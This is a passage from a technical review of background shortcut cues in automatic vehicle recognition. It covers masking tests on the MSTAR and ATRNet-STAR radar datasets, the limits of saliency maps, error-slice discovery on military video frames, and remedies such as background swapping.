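| clutter and shadow | 27% |
| vehicle only | 34% |
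| clutter only | 23% |
| shadow only | 16% |

Hiding the clutter lowered accuracy almost as much as hiding the vehicle. This suggests that the network relied heavily on clutter, which fits the clutter shares that Li and colleagues calculated with Shapley values. But the frozen network had not been trained on chips with large black areas, and the results for individual vehicles suggest that such chips disrupted its predictions. With only the clutter visible, it recognised 97% of ZIL-131 trucks and 70% of BTR-70 carriers, but no D7 bulldozers, T-62s or T-72s. A network that defaulted to "ZIL-131" for uncertain inputs would produce much the same pattern, a possibility Belloni and colleagues mention when discussing the truck.

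The bulldozer result has a similar problem. The network recognised 80% of D7 chips from the shadow alone. The D7 may have a distinctive shadow, or the network may label any nearly black chip "D7", since a chip that shows only a shadow is almost entirely black. A table of the labels it gave to each vehicle's chips would help distinguish these explanations, because in the second case it would also label other vehicles' chips "D7".

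The available evidence suggests that most vehicles in MSTAR can be identified from background clutter alone and that ordinary networks rely on this clutter considerably, but there is no reliable percentage for how much.

### The same ground in training and test

The data split also complicates the 63.3% for ATRNet-STAR. For the same-scene test, Liu and colleagues randomly assigned 70% of the images to training and 30% to testing. Their radar recorded each view of a vehicle in four polarisations (combinations of the direction in which the radio waves vibrate when sent and when received), producing four images of the same ground from the same position.

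If the random draw treated those four images separately, the chance that at least one of the other three views of a test chip is in the training set is 1 − 0.3³, or 97%. A background-only network could do well by matching a patch of ground to a training chip and repeating that chip's label, without learning any general link between vehicle types and terrain. Shaya avoided making new random splits because images from neighbouring angles are near-duplicates, but the test uses the official split, which is also random.

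Liu and colleagues moved vehicles around in the city and factory scenes, but they say that cost and time kept them from doing it often. If a van stood beside the same wall through most of a collection, a network could identify the van by the wall. The 63.3% therefore probably reflects recognition of particular places as well as kinds of terrain. It is still a valid reason for caution about the 90.8%, because the full-chip network could use the same places.

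### New scenes

Shaya's scene-change test removes this help by training the networks on sandstone and bare soil and testing them on the factory, city and woodland scenes. On held-out chips from the training scenes, the full-chip network scored 96.8% and the background-only network 75.6%. On the new scenes, those scores fell to 22.8% and 6.9%. The mask position alone gave 5.2%, so the background contributed almost nothing that carried over to the new scenes.

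Training and testing on the target-only input raised accuracy by 8 points, to 30.8%. Accuracy rose in every new scene, from 23.9% to 32.5% in the factory, from 22.2% to 30.2% in the city and from 20.0% to 23.9% in woodland. These gains are better evidence that ordinary networks use the background than the background-only scores are, because removing the background would not have helped if the networks had ignored it.

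Shaya concludes that the background misleads the network on new scenes. The network may have learned to associate certain ground with certain vehicles and applied that association to similar-looking ground. Or strong echoes from walls and trees, which the training scenes largely lacked, may disrupt its classification without biasing it towards any particular vehicle. Checking whether the wrong answers tend to be vehicles whose training ground resembled the new ground would help to separate these explanations. More varied clutter in training might fix the disruption but leave the learned association in place.

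Most of the loss remained after masking. The full-chip network lost 74 points between the old scenes and the new ones, and the target-only network lost 64, so the ground outside the square accounts for only about 10 points.

More than two-thirds of a typical "target-only" image is still background, because the square measures 80 by 80 pixels (6,400 in all) while the median vehicle box measures 45 by 45 (2,025). A tighter square might raise the accuracy further, but Shaya did not try one on ATRNet-STAR.

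The vehicles also look different in the new scenes. Liu and colleagues show that the same vehicle at the same angle has a different radar signature from scene to scene, because a building's shadow can hide part of it and nearby trees add echoes. Radar also places objects by distance, and the top of a tree is closer to the aircraft than its base. The treetop is therefore shifted towards the radar in the image and can appear on top of a vehicle standing in front of the tree, an effect called layover. A mask around the vehicle cannot remove the treetop's echo, because the two overlap in the image.

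Shaya's results are broadly consistent with the published ones. Liu and colleagues tested eight networks that, like Shaya's, used only the strength of the echoes, and they scored between 12.9% and 33.6% on the new scenes. The best, HDANet, also learned to separate the vehicle from its surroundings during training, which fits Shaya's finding. But their ConvNeXt scored 16.5% overall and 4.2% in woodland, while Shaya's scored 22.8% and 20.0%. Differences in training can therefore change these scores nearly as much as the mask did. The 8-point gain from the mask is a fair comparison because both inputs had the same training recipe, but another recipe could give a larger or smaller gain.

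In an earlier MSTAR study, *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer*, Dong, Han and colleagues (2023) found that two ordinary CNNs became less accurate as the visible square around the vehicle grew from 40 pixels wide to the full 128. Shaya's MSTAR networks did not gain from masking, scoring 98.5% on the target-only input and 99.1% on the full chip. Dong and colleagues used no random shifts or flips in training and started from lower accuracy, so the extra pixels may have reduced their networks' accuracy more.

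### Learning which vehicles go with which conditions

The scene-change training set is also uneven, because most vehicle types appear on sandstone but not on bare soil. Shaya did not test how this affects a network, but a separate experiment with the radar's viewing angle tested the same kind of imbalance on whole chips.

In one version, a network trained on images of all 40 types at 15 degrees scored 22.4% when tested at 60 degrees. Shaya then included some 60-degree images in the training data for 30 of the types, keeping the total number of images per type the same. Accuracy on the other ten types fell to 9.0%, averaged over four choices of the ten. The network classified 89.5% of the chips from those ten types as one of the 30 types it had trained on at 60 degrees, compared with the 75% expected from uniform guessing.

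Shaya's explanation is that the network had learned to associate the look of a 60-degree image with those 30 types. Terrain could work the same way. If a training library contains woodland images of only some vehicles, a network could learn to associate woodland with those vehicles. Adding more woodland images of them could then lower accuracy on vehicles that the library doesn't show in woodland.

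### A network pretrained on radar images

ConvNeXt was pretrained on photographs, so a network pretrained on radar images might make better use of the vehicle. In *SARATR-X*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) pretrained a network on 186,600 radar images of vehicles, ships, aircraft and other objects. They used masked image modelling, which needs no labels. It hides patches of an image and trains the network to predict something about the hidden parts from the visible ones.

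Their network predicts ratios between the average brightness on opposite sides of each point, rather than the hidden pixels themselves, because radar images are full of speckle. Speckle is a grainy pattern that arises when the many small echoes within one pixel reinforce or cancel each other. It multiplies the brightness of a surface, so it causes larger swings in bright areas than in dark ones. With ratios, an edge between areas of brightness 100 and 50 counts the same as an edge between 10 and 5.

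Shaya adjusted this network to each task and repeated the removal tests:

| Test and input | ConvNeXt | SARATR-X |
|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, full | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| MSTAR, background only | 73.3% | 79.2% |
| ATRNet-STAR same scenes, full | 90.8% | 91.3% |
| ATRNet-STAR same scenes, background only | 63.3% | 67.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR new scenes, full | 22.8% | 16.8% |
| ATRNet-STAR new scenes, target only | 30.8% | 26.1% |
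| ATRNet-STAR new scenes, background only | 6.9% | 6.0% |

In every run, SARATR-X scored 4 to 6 points higher than ConvNeXt when given only the background on familiar terrain, although the two were about equally accurate on full chips. Shaya concludes that SARATR-X relies more on the background. But Shaya retrained the networks on masked chips, so the experiment supports only the weaker claim that SARATR-X can extract more from the background when it receives nothing else.

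The new scenes offer a rough check on whether SARATR-X relies more on background than ConvNeXt does. If so, it should gain more when the background is removed. It gained 9.3 points and ConvNeXt gained 8.0. This difference is in the expected direction but is about as large as the variation between training runs, so it is only weak evidence of greater reliance.

SARATR-X may also have had an advantage on MSTAR because its pretraining collection included the whole public MSTAR set, and so probably the test chips, though without their labels. Shaya does not discuss this. The overlap cannot explain the gain on ATRNet-STAR, which was not in the collection, but it could account for some of the 5.9-point gain on MSTAR.

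Shaya also enlarged the chips from 128 to 224 pixels for SARATR-X and did not search for the best training settings for either network. In Liu and colleagues' scene-change test, SARATR-X beat ConvNeXt by 19.5% to 16.5%, the opposite of Shaya's ranking. Both sets of results support the more modest conclusion that pretraining on radar images did not solve the scene-change problem.

Shaya's paper is a single-author preprint that uses one main architecture and one training recipe for each network. The three seeds show that the results do not depend on lucky random choices, but not whether a different recipe would change them. The MSTAR result is the most secure because it agrees with two decades of earlier work. The ATRNet-STAR results are new and another group needs to repeat them, which the public code should make easier.

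### Why pasting is harder with radar

None of these tests puts a vehicle on different ground. A bird pasted into another photograph looks much the same, but a vehicle's appearance in a radar image depends more on its surroundings.

The most obvious difficulty is the shadow, which helps to identify the vehicle but stays behind when the vehicle is cut out along its outline. Pasting the vehicle without its shadow creates an image that no radar would record. If the new background still has its original vehicle's shadow, the image contains evidence of two vehicles. Pasting the shadow too works better, but only if the new ground is flat and the radar imaged it from a similar angle.

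Radar waves can also bounce between the side of a vehicle and the ground before they return. These echoes travel farther, so the radar can place them beyond the surface that reflected them, in pixels that look like clutter. Belloni and colleagues note that these echoes carry information about the vehicle's height and three-dimensional structure. The echoes differ in strength on wet tarmac and dry sand, so moving a vehicle to new ground would change part of its own signature. In one of their experiments on scale models, a network used parts of the background, and the researchers could not tell whether it was relying on a shortcut or on these echoes.

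Pixels at the edge of the vehicle raise another problem because they contain echoes from both vehicle and ground, which add together as waves. Echoes of strength 3 and 4 can combine to anything from 1, when they oppose each other, to 7, when they reinforce each other. An ordinary chip stores only the combined strength, so nobody can work out how much of an edge pixel came from the old ground. MSTAR and ATRNet-STAR also supply data that keep the timing of the waves. Engineers could use these data to add a vehicle to new ground more realistically, but they would still have to separate it from the old ground first.

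Radar images also contain artifacts specific to each collection. *End-to-End ATR Leveraging Deep Learning* (2022) lists leftover blur, uneven illumination and background statistics that differ from those of photographs. A vehicle from one flight pasted into clutter from another may not match the clutter in sharpness or speckle grain. A network could learn to detect the join, or the join could lower its accuracy.

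A blank square is less neutral in radar images than in photographs. A zero pixel means that no echo came back, as in a deep shadow, so a square of zeros resembles a very large shadow. Liu and colleagues similarly note that real occlusion looks different from the zeroed pixels some tests use to imitate a hidden vehicle. Belloni and colleagues suggest filling the blanked region with values drawn from the clutter's brightness distribution.

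### Controls that radar tests still lack

The main thing missing is a radar counterpart of Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand, which is needed to calculate a BG-gap. Shaya cites work by Geng and colleagues in which accuracy on MSTAR fell to 50–60% after they swapped the clutter in the test chips. Some of this large drop may come from the pasting itself.

A radar version could work like this:

1. Take pairs of chips that the radar recorded at the same depression angle and from a similar direction.
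2. Cut out each vehicle with its shadow and a narrow strip of the surrounding ground, which keeps most of the bounced echoes.
3. Paste it onto clutter from another chip of the same class, and onto clutter from a random class. Leave the brightness of the clutter alone, because it is one of the cues under test.
4. Paste each vehicle back into its own chip after the same processing, to measure the damage from the processing alone.
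5. Test an ordinary network, trained on whole chips, on all three sets without retraining it.

The strip of old ground would appear in both mixed sets, so it should shrink the measured gap. Accurate outlines are also scarce. The MSTAR outlines do not always match the radar image, and they cover only the standard test. ATRNet-STAR has rectangles around its vehicles but no outlines. Shaya mentions pasting vehicles onto other backgrounds as a possible training remedy but leaves it to later work.

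Shaya recommends that every paper on radar recognition report background-only accuracy, target-only accuracy and mask size alongside its main score. Shaya also recommends adding the mask-position test for chips with off-centre vehicles. For tests at a new viewing angle, Shaya asks papers to state the gap to the nearest training angle and whether the amount of training data stayed fixed.

The removal tests need only two extra training runs per setting, so there is little reason to omit them. To make them more useful, researchers should report the sizes of both the vehicle and the mask, so that readers can tell how much ground a "target-only" image contains. They should also run the network trained on full chips on the masked test chips, which needs no further training, and publish its predicted labels. When a dataset includes several scenes, the most informative comparison is between full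 and target-only input on scenes absent from training. MSTAR has too few scenes for this comparison.

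## Searching for unsuspected background cues in military photographs

Removal and swap tests check only cues that somebody already suspects. If most photographs of one vehicle were taken on the same overcast afternoon and nobody noticed, nobody will think to swap the sky. Researchers look for unsuspected cues in two main ways. They inspect attribution maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a classifier's answer, or they use error-slice discovery, in which software sorts the test images into groups and an evaluator checks which groups contain many errors.

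### How Grad-CAM makes a map

Grad-CAM is a widely used way of making attribution maps. By the last layers of a CNN, the photograph has become a set of feature maps. Each is a coarse grid that records how strongly one pattern, such as a row of wheels or a patch of gravel, appears at each position. Grad-CAM combines these grids into one:

1. Choose a class, such as "tank". For each feature map k, calculate how much the class score would rise if the map's values increased slightly, and average this over all positions. The result is the map's weight, a_k.
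2. At each position, multiply the value in every feature map by that map's weight and add up the products.
3. Replace negative totals with zero, stretch the grid to the size of the photograph and display it in colour.

If A_k(i, j) is the value of feature map k at position (i, j), the result is

M(i, j) = max(0, Σ_k a_k A_k(i, j))

Suppose a network has three feature maps, with weights of 0.5 for tank tracks, 0.3 for gravel and −0.4 for wheels. A position with a track value of 4 scores 2.0, and a position on the ground with a gravel value of 5 scores 1.5. Both appear warm on the heatmap, and the warm gravel should make a viewer suspect that the network relies on the background. A position with a wheel value of 3 scores −1.2, which is set to zero, so the heatmap doesn't show evidence against the class.

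The map shows where the evidence is but not what it is. If a patch of grass is warm, the classifier could be using the grass's colour, its texture or the line where it meets the road. A cue that covers the whole picture evenly, such as haze, produces no distinct patch. The grid is also coarse (7 by 7 in a ResNet-50), so a small vehicle can share a cell with the ground beside it. Wang and Lu also found that by the late layers, evidence from the background has spread to other positions.

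Other methods work directly on pixels. Gradient maps show how much the score would change with each pixel, and SmoothGrad averages these maps over several noisy copies of the image. SHAP estimates Shapley values by repeatedly hiding random patches. Li and colleagues used Shapley values on radar chips.

### What people find in the maps

Saliency maps have exposed unsuspected cues. *Deep neural network or dermatologist?* (2019) compares two melanoma classifiers that performed equally well, and the maps for one of them highlighted the dark corners of the photographs. This problem was easy to spot because the corners contain no lesion. The paper also warns that inspecting maps by eye becomes impractical for large test sets.

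It is harder to show that saliency maps work reliably when the viewer doesn't know what to look for. On CelebA, where the misleading cue is gender, *ViG-Bias* (2024) found that Grad-CAM maps tended to highlight the face instead of the hair in pictures that break the usual link between gender and hair colour. But the researchers already knew the cue and measured how much the maps overlapped with the face.

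Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested the harder case, where the cue is not known in advance. They added a hospital tag, a stripe or a background blur to X-rays and dog photographs. They then trained some networks to depend on one of these cues, and checked this by adding the cue to images that lacked it. They classed a network as defective if the cue switched more than 85% of these images to the class associated with it, and as normal if it switched fewer than 10%.

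The maps highlighted the tag for normal networks as well as for defective networks that used it. In the dog photographs, the similarity between the map and an ideal map of the tag alone (on a scale where 1 means identical) was 0.71 to 0.88 for defective networks and 0.73 to 0.81 for normal ones. Perhaps gradient maps highlight the tag because it has sharp edges. The blurred background, the planted cue most like a change of weather or terrain, was the hardest to detect, even for someone looking for it.

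The same researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Among people who had not been warned about planted cues, those who saw SmoothGrad maps gave the defective classifier a median of 3, compared with 4 from those who saw only its predictions. The maps raised some doubt, but not enough for people to reject the classifier. People who had been warned and saw SmoothGrad maps also gave the defective classifier a median of 3, and gave the normal one a 4. Only TCAV brought the defective classifier down to 2, but it measures a network's response to a concept the user defines in advance, so it is of little help with an unsuspected cue.

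These experiments used gradient maps, so Grad-CAM might perform differently. But other studies also find that maps give people limited help. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) found in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* that maps could reveal reliance on a background, yet people still failed to identify defective models and relied mainly on the predictions. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) reports that people answered questions about a CNN correctly 60.7% of the time with maps, which was better than without them but still low. In *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), people became worse at predicting a classifier's answers after seeing maps that carried no information about it. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of 68 user studies, concludes that maps help in some tasks but that the evidence has dampened early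 optimism about them.

Part of the problem may be that people cannot see all the information in a heat map. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, trained 100 networks to depend on a planted cue in simple drawings and 100 networks without it. They then trained another classifier to judge from a heat map which kind of network had produced it. On maps from networks it had not seen before, this classifier was right 80% of the time for a planted square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise, compared with 50% for guessing. The maps therefore contained information about the cue, which Cardozo and colleagues think people often cannot see. However, someone who does not know the cue could not build this classifier, because it learned from networks with the cue deliberately planted.

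A saliency map cannot highlight something that is missing from the test image. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a sheep-or-cow classifier whose training pictures contained a planted red patch. The classifier mislabelled a sheep without the patch as a cow, and the Grad-CAM map of that picture could not show why. Tracing the error to the most influential training picture revealed the patch. A network that relies on roads to recognize trucks could fail in the same way on a truck on grass, and the map would have no road to highlight.

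Maps may be more useful as a warning about individual predictions. The melanoma paper suggests ignoring a prediction when the map falls on an irrelevant region, and *PAHD* (2024) makes a similar suggestion for radar chips, after finding that the influential pixels in misclassified chips were scattered over the background. However, a map that falls on the vehicle does not show that the network is using the right features.

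### Repairing a known confusion in thermal images

An evaluator who already knows which error to explain has an easier task. Mital and colleagues used maps to explain a known error on the DSIAC thermal videos. They trained a detector, a program that draws a box around each vehicle and names it, on real frames and tested it on vehicles turned about 90 degrees from those in training. To cover the missing angles, they rendered 9,000 synthetic frames from 3D models in a game engine. This raised the detector's mean average precision, a score that combines finding vehicles with naming them correctly, from 90.0% to 94.6%.

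They then used SHAP to compare the detector's correct answers with its common mistakes. When it mistook an SUV for a BTR-70 armoured carrier, the maps highlighted the SUV's hot bonnet, which in some views is in the same place as the BTR-70's hot exhaust. Mital and colleagues made the synthetic SUV's surface less shiny, so that it looked more like the real one, and these mistakes fell from 57 to 24. The detector also confused the ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft vehicle with the BTR-70, so they darkened its hot engine panel, which made the synthetic images less realistic. Together, the changes raised the score to 96.1%.

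The maps therefore contributed 1.5 points, while adding synthetic images had contributed 4.6. Two larger versions of the detector gained 0.8 and 1.1 points from the same changes. Mital and colleagues calculated the maps on test images, so the gain on new images may be smaller.

Their changes concerned parts of vehicles, but they also measured how much the detector relied on the background. When it was trained on real frames alone, only 39% of the SHAP contributions came from inside the vehicle's box, so most of the evidence came from the surroundings. Adding the first synthetic frames raised the share from inside the box to 54%. The videos have similar, stationary backgrounds, so the test could not show whether this shift would help against new backgrounds.

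### Sorting test images into groups

Error-slice discovery replaces much of the looking with software. A slice is a group of images that have something in common, such as snow, and on which the classifier does badly. Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, developed a version for military use at TNO, a Dutch research organisation. It has five steps:

1. Run the classifier on the test images and record which answers are right.
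2. Pass the same images through CLIP, which turns each one into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Images with similar content get similar lists.
3. Average the embeddings of each class and subtract this average from every image in the class. The largest object tends to dominate an embedding, so the subtraction should leave mostly the surroundings.
4. Compress what is left to ten numbers per image and let a clustering algorithm look for dense groups. Images that fit no group stay unassigned.
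5. Show ten images from each group to a vision-language model (here GPT-5 mini), ask for five words on what they have in common, and compare the classifier's accuracy across the groups.

This design adapts Domino, a 2022 method that also uses the errors to form the groups. *HiBug2* (2025) works in the opposite order. A model first proposes visual attributes and labels the images with them, and the software then looks for attributes that are associated with errors. This resembles an automatic version of the class-by-terrain table, but it can miss a cue that is not among the proposed attributes.

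*CB-SLICE* (2026) points out that many of these methods find groups of errors without explaining their cause. In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) look for the cause by splitting the classifier's internal features into concepts and calculating how each would have to change to correct a mistake. If a network associates roads with trucks, correcting a truck that it missed on a firing range means strengthening the "road" concept, and correcting a tank on a road that it called a truck means weakening it. A concept that shows this pattern is probably a shortcut, and the method can identify it without images labeled for roads.

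All these methods depend on the network making mistakes. If every tank in the test set is on the firing range, relying on the range causes no mistakes, so the methods have no slice to find.

A person still has to interpret the slices, and Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested how well this works. They showed 15 computer-science students groups of everyday photographs in which a network had often missed an object, and asked them to describe where it fails. One group led all three students who saw it to the answer "broccoli on pizza". The researchers then collected other photographs that matched each description and counted it as correct if accuracy on them was at least 20 points below the average for that object. They could check 136 of the 180 descriptions this way:

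| Source of the groups | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| random sample of errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

Only Domino's advantage over the random sample was statistically significant. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs in a group were correct 60% of the time, about the same as the 61% for all groups from the two tools. Johnson and colleagues suspect that the tools select the photographs the model gets wrong within a category, which makes the model seem to fail on the whole category. The three students who saw each group disagreed on the description for 75% of the groups. A description is therefore a hypothesis to be tested on new photographs or with a background swap.

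### Dog breeds

*GH-ESD* (2025) notes that researchers mostly test slice discovery on simplified problems such as Waterbirds. Alblas and colleagues wanted to know whether the method would work on military images. They started with dogs as a favourable case, because many photographs of dogs in different places are available online.

The researchers' dog breed classifier was right on 90% of 887 test images. The search found nine clusters that made sense to a person, including puppies, dogs on furniture, dogs in snow and dogs at shows. The researchers checked the main words of eight descriptions by hand and found that they fitted between 79% and 100% of the images. But 469 images (53%) belonged to no cluster, and judging by the published accuracies, these include about half of the classifier's errors.

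The worst cluster, which GPT-5 mini described with terms such as cluttered backgrounds and low resolution, had an accuracy of 71%, with four errors in 14 images. A random group of 14 images would have four or more errors about 4% of the time, so one such result among nine clusters is not surprising. This result doesn't establish a weakness, but the cluster is worth investigating with more photographs.

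In a second experiment, the researchers damaged every test image in one of five ways: artificial snow, artificial rain, motion blur, black bars, or a black area over part of the image. Accuracy fell to 38%, and the search put every image into one of three clusters, one with the snow and rain, one with most of the black bars, and one with the blur and blacked-out areas. It picked up mild damage as readily as severe damage. This shows that the method can sort conditions that affect the whole set, but finding a rare condition among mostly normal photographs would be a harder test.

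### Vehicles in three videos

For the military test, Alblas and colleagues cut 289 images of vehicles out of three public videos from Ukraine. The classifier was CLIP itself, which can compare an image with the names of the classes without further training. It was right on 81%, 45% and 88% of the images in the three videos. These are the clusters, with the first three terms of each description:

| Description | Images | Accuracy |
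|---|---|---|
| silhouette, color, angle | 57 | 44% |
| angle, lighting, color | 34 | 82% |
| road, forest, frontal | 50 | 84% |
| viewpoint, background, lighting | 26 | 100% |
| snow-covered background, armored vehicles, side view | 61 | 79% |
| viewpoint, snow, low contrast | 15 | 100% |
| (unassigned) snowy road, overhead angle, low contrast | 46 | 89% |

The first cluster matches the second video, which has poor footage, almost exactly. The other two videos are spread over several clusters. The search therefore found the material on which the classifier fails, but the file names would have identified it too. The first cluster's description doesn't mention the poor image quality. Several descriptions contain little information, and "angle", "lighting" and "background" are among the examples the researchers gave GPT-5 mini in their instructions.

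The clusters also cannot show why the classifier fails on the second video, because the effects of the video's image quality, ground, light and vehicles cannot be separated. Using CLIP as both classifier and search tool made the test easier in one way, since any cue the classifier used was present in the embeddings. A separately trained network might rely on a cue that CLIP hardly represents.

The vehicle clusters nevertheless had the better silhouette score, 0.83 against 0.67 for the dogs. For each image, this score compares the average distance a to the other images in its cluster with the average distance b to those in the nearest other cluster:

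silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A score near 1 means tight, well-separated clusters. Frames from one video look alike, so they form tight clusters almost automatically. The score was higher for the vehicles than for the dogs, even though the researchers had chosen their clustering settings to maximise it on the dogs.

Alblas and colleagues combined the Ukraine set with photographs from public sources and frames from a European defence project, for a total of 2,197 images. Adding these images did not solve the problem, as most of the 22 clusters contained images from only one of the three sources.

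### Why the class average contained the background

Alblas and colleagues attribute the weak result to the subtraction in the third step, which assumes that an embedding is roughly the sum of an object and its surroundings. The class average isolates the object only if the surroundings vary enough to cancel out. They suggest that this fails for military vehicles because CLIP's training data contained few of them and because the vehicles appear in monotonous surroundings.

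Subtracting the class average removes a background that is the same in every image of a class. Suppose, as a simplified example, that one number in the embedding is +1 for snow and −1 for forest. If tanks appear equally often in both, their average is 0, and subtracting it leaves the surroundings intact. If tanks appear only in snow, their average is +1, and subtracting it leaves 0, so the search can't detect the snow. If trucks appear equally often in both, an image of a truck in the same snow keeps its +1. Images from one snowy video would then separate by vehicle. This fits TNO's observation that two of the clusters contained frames from the same video and differed visibly only in the vehicles.

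By the same arithmetic, the method should work well if 95% of the tanks are in snow. The class average is then 0.9, and subtracting it leaves 0.1 for a tank in snow and −1.9 for a tank in forest. The rare forest images stand out, and a network that relies on snow would fail on them. However, the test set needs enough of these images to form a cluster, and a set from three videos may have none.

For evidence, the researchers calculated the silhouette score of the embeddings again, with the true classes as the clusters. For dogs, the score fell from 0.64 to −0.13 after the subtraction, so the breeds had formed clear groups and the subtraction mixed them. For the Ukraine images, it hardly changed because the vehicle classes had not formed clear groups. The distribution of distances between the Ukraine embeddings also had three peaks, one for each video, which remained after the subtraction.

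They also counted how many independent directions they needed to capture 90% of the variation in the embeddings: 30 for the Ukraine images, 99 for all the military images and 140 for the dogs. This comparison is harder to interpret because the dog set has 93 breeds, and having more classes itself adds variation.

Alblas and colleagues say they cannot separate the two causes from their results. The classes in the combined military set formed clear groups before the subtraction, scoring 0.75 against 0.64 for the dogs. CLIP may therefore recognise military vehicles well enough when the pictures vary, in which case monotonous pictures would be the main problem. But the three sources label their vehicles differently, so some of the classes may differ by source rather than by vehicle.

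The crops limit what the search can find because they leave out most of the scene. *VISLIX* (2025), a slice-discovery tool for detectors, also embeds a wider window around each object. In one example, the wider window showed that some barrels were in a motorcycle sidecar, which probably explained the detector's error. A wider window would help with detectors, which receive the whole frame, but not with a classifier that receives only the crop.

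For video, Alblas and colleagues propose subtracting each video's average instead of each class's average. This would remove the ground, weather and light that a video's frames share. It might help an evaluator find errors caused by odd angles or half-hidden vehicles, but it would also remove most of the background cues.

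## Civilian remedies when military data are scarce

Once an evaluator finds a background cue, engineers can try to train a network that ignores it. Civilian researchers have developed several remedies, but each depends on something that a small set of vehicle images may not contain. Such sets most often lack images of a vehicle on ground where photographers did not usually find it.

### Thirty empty groups

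Suppose that a dataset has 300 images of each of ten vehicle types, A to J, and that the network has to work on four terrains. That makes 40 groups. If the photographers recorded each type at only one site, ten groups contain images and 30 contain none:

| Vehicle types | Grass | Sand | Woodland | Road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 300 each | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D, E, F | 0 | 300 each | 0 | 0 |
| G, H | 0 | 0 | 300 each | 0 |
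| I, J | 0 | 0 | 0 | 300 each |

Group DRO raises the weight of the group with the highest loss, but an empty group has no images from which to compute a loss. The correction that Sagawa and colleagues add for small groups, C/√n_g, is also undefined when n_g is zero. The groups that do contain images are the ten vehicle types, so the method can shift weight from type A to type D, but type A still appears only on grass.

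Last-layer retraining has the same problem. Its balanced set would contain equal numbers of images from each of the ten filled groups, but a grass-detecting feature would still be present in every image of type A and in none of type D. In Mital and colleagues' toy formula, the difference between the two averages is 1 both before and after balancing. Balancing works on Waterbirds only because each class has some images on the other background.

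A network can do well on all ten filled groups without learning how type A differs from type D, because it can use the ground to narrow the choice to two or three types and the vehicle to choose among those.

Terrain labels are no help for MSTAR either, because every image would have the same one, grass.

Roder and Schweighofer measured the effect of empty groups on Waterbirds. They removed the 240 training images where bird and background do not match (5% of the set) and trained on the rest. These are the worst-group accuracies, averaged over five runs:

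| Method | All four groups | Two groups empty |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Standard training, heavy augmentation | 74.3% | 15.9% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| Last-layer retraining | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| Automated background swapping | 93.0% | 92.2% |

When two groups had no images, Group DRO and last-layer retraining both did worse than standard training. Heavy augmentation, which blends pairs of images, pastes rectangles from one image into another and changes the colours, did not help either. The comparison puts these methods at a slight disadvantage, because the researchers tuned the settings on the full dataset and reused them on the reduced one. But an engineer with empty groups would have no mismatched images to tune on.

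### Filling the groups by swapping backgrounds

The last row of the table is Roder and Schweighofer's own method, AutoBackSwap, which makes the missing images out of the existing ones:

1. A person marks the object in a few hundred training images, on a coarse grid of 16 by 16 squares. For Waterbirds, one annotator marked 287 images in a little over four hours.
2. A small network learns from these examples to mark the object in the whole training set.
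3. Software cuts out each object, keeping only the squares where the network is confident, so that little of the old ground comes along. It also makes a background by removing every square that might contain part of the object.
4. A generative network fills the hole in each background.
5. During training, the software rotates, resizes and moves each object at random, pastes it onto a randomly chosen background, and keeps the object's label.

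The fifth step needs no terrain labels. The software picks a class at random, with equal chances, and then a background from that class's images. In the example above, all ten vehicle types would appear on grass 30% of the time, on sand 30%, in woodland 20% and on a road 20%, so the terrain would no longer predict the type.

Roder and Schweighofer also generated 4,096 pictures of sedans, minivans, SUVs and pickup trucks in four settings (urban, highway, rural and off-road). In training, two vehicle types appeared in two of the settings and the other two types in the rest. In testing, the pairs swapped settings, so a network that used the setting to rule out two types would always rule out the correct type. On the worst group, standard training scored 9.5%, last-layer retraining 9.2%, Group DRO 4.8% and AutoBackSwap 87.2%.

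Xiao and colleagues' network became less accurate on ordinary photographs when it was trained on random backgrounds. AutoBackSwap showed no such loss on the full Waterbirds set, where its average accuracy was 95.0%, compared with 93.6% for standard training. However, Waterbirds is a poor test for this loss because its test images are also cut-and-paste pictures. The other two datasets in the study consist of computer-generated pictures, so the effect on accuracy with real photographs is still unknown.

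The method depends on the quality of the marks. Accuracy fell only slightly when the researchers counted a square as "bird" if it contained even one pixel of bird, but it fell sharply when they counted only squares that the bird filled completely. The second rule leaves parts of the object in the background. A tank's gun barrel is usually narrower than a square, so it would stay in the picture, and the software could then paste a truck next to it. How the holes are filled matters less. Replacing the generative network with the average colour of the scene lowered worst-group accuracy by only about two points.

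A small vehicle dataset can meet the first requirement, since marking the vehicles takes only an afternoon. Varied backgrounds are harder to find. If every image comes from one field, swapping backgrounds only shuffles patches of that field. This would break the link between a vehicle and its particular patch, but the network would still have no woodland to train on. Engineers can add pictures of empty terrain, which they can collect without access to a tank.

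Swapping backgrounds also leaves cues on the object itself, as Roder and Schweighofer warn. If all the images of one vehicle were taken on the same overcast afternoon, the cut-out keeps that flat light on every new background. In thermal images, a vehicle recorded at noon and pasted onto ground recorded at night has a contrast that no camera would record. In radar images, the shadow and the echoes between vehicle and ground cause the problems described earlier.

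### Pretraining a network to ignore backgrounds

AutoBackSwap has to process each new dataset. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, instead make a network insensitive to backgrounds once, before it meets the dataset of interest. They start from CLIP or SigLIP 2, a newer model of the same kind. Their method, background-invariant anchor pretraining, relies on a property of these models: the embedding of a scene is close to the sum of the embeddings of its object and its background. The procedure is as follows:

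1. Cut out an object and paste it onto ten random backgrounds.
2. Pass the ten pictures through a frozen copy of the model and average the embeddings. The average, scaled to length 1, is the object's anchor.
3. Paste the same object onto five random backgrounds per pass and adjust the model until the embedding of each picture points in the same direction as the anchor.
4. Freeze the model and fit a single new layer on the dataset of interest.

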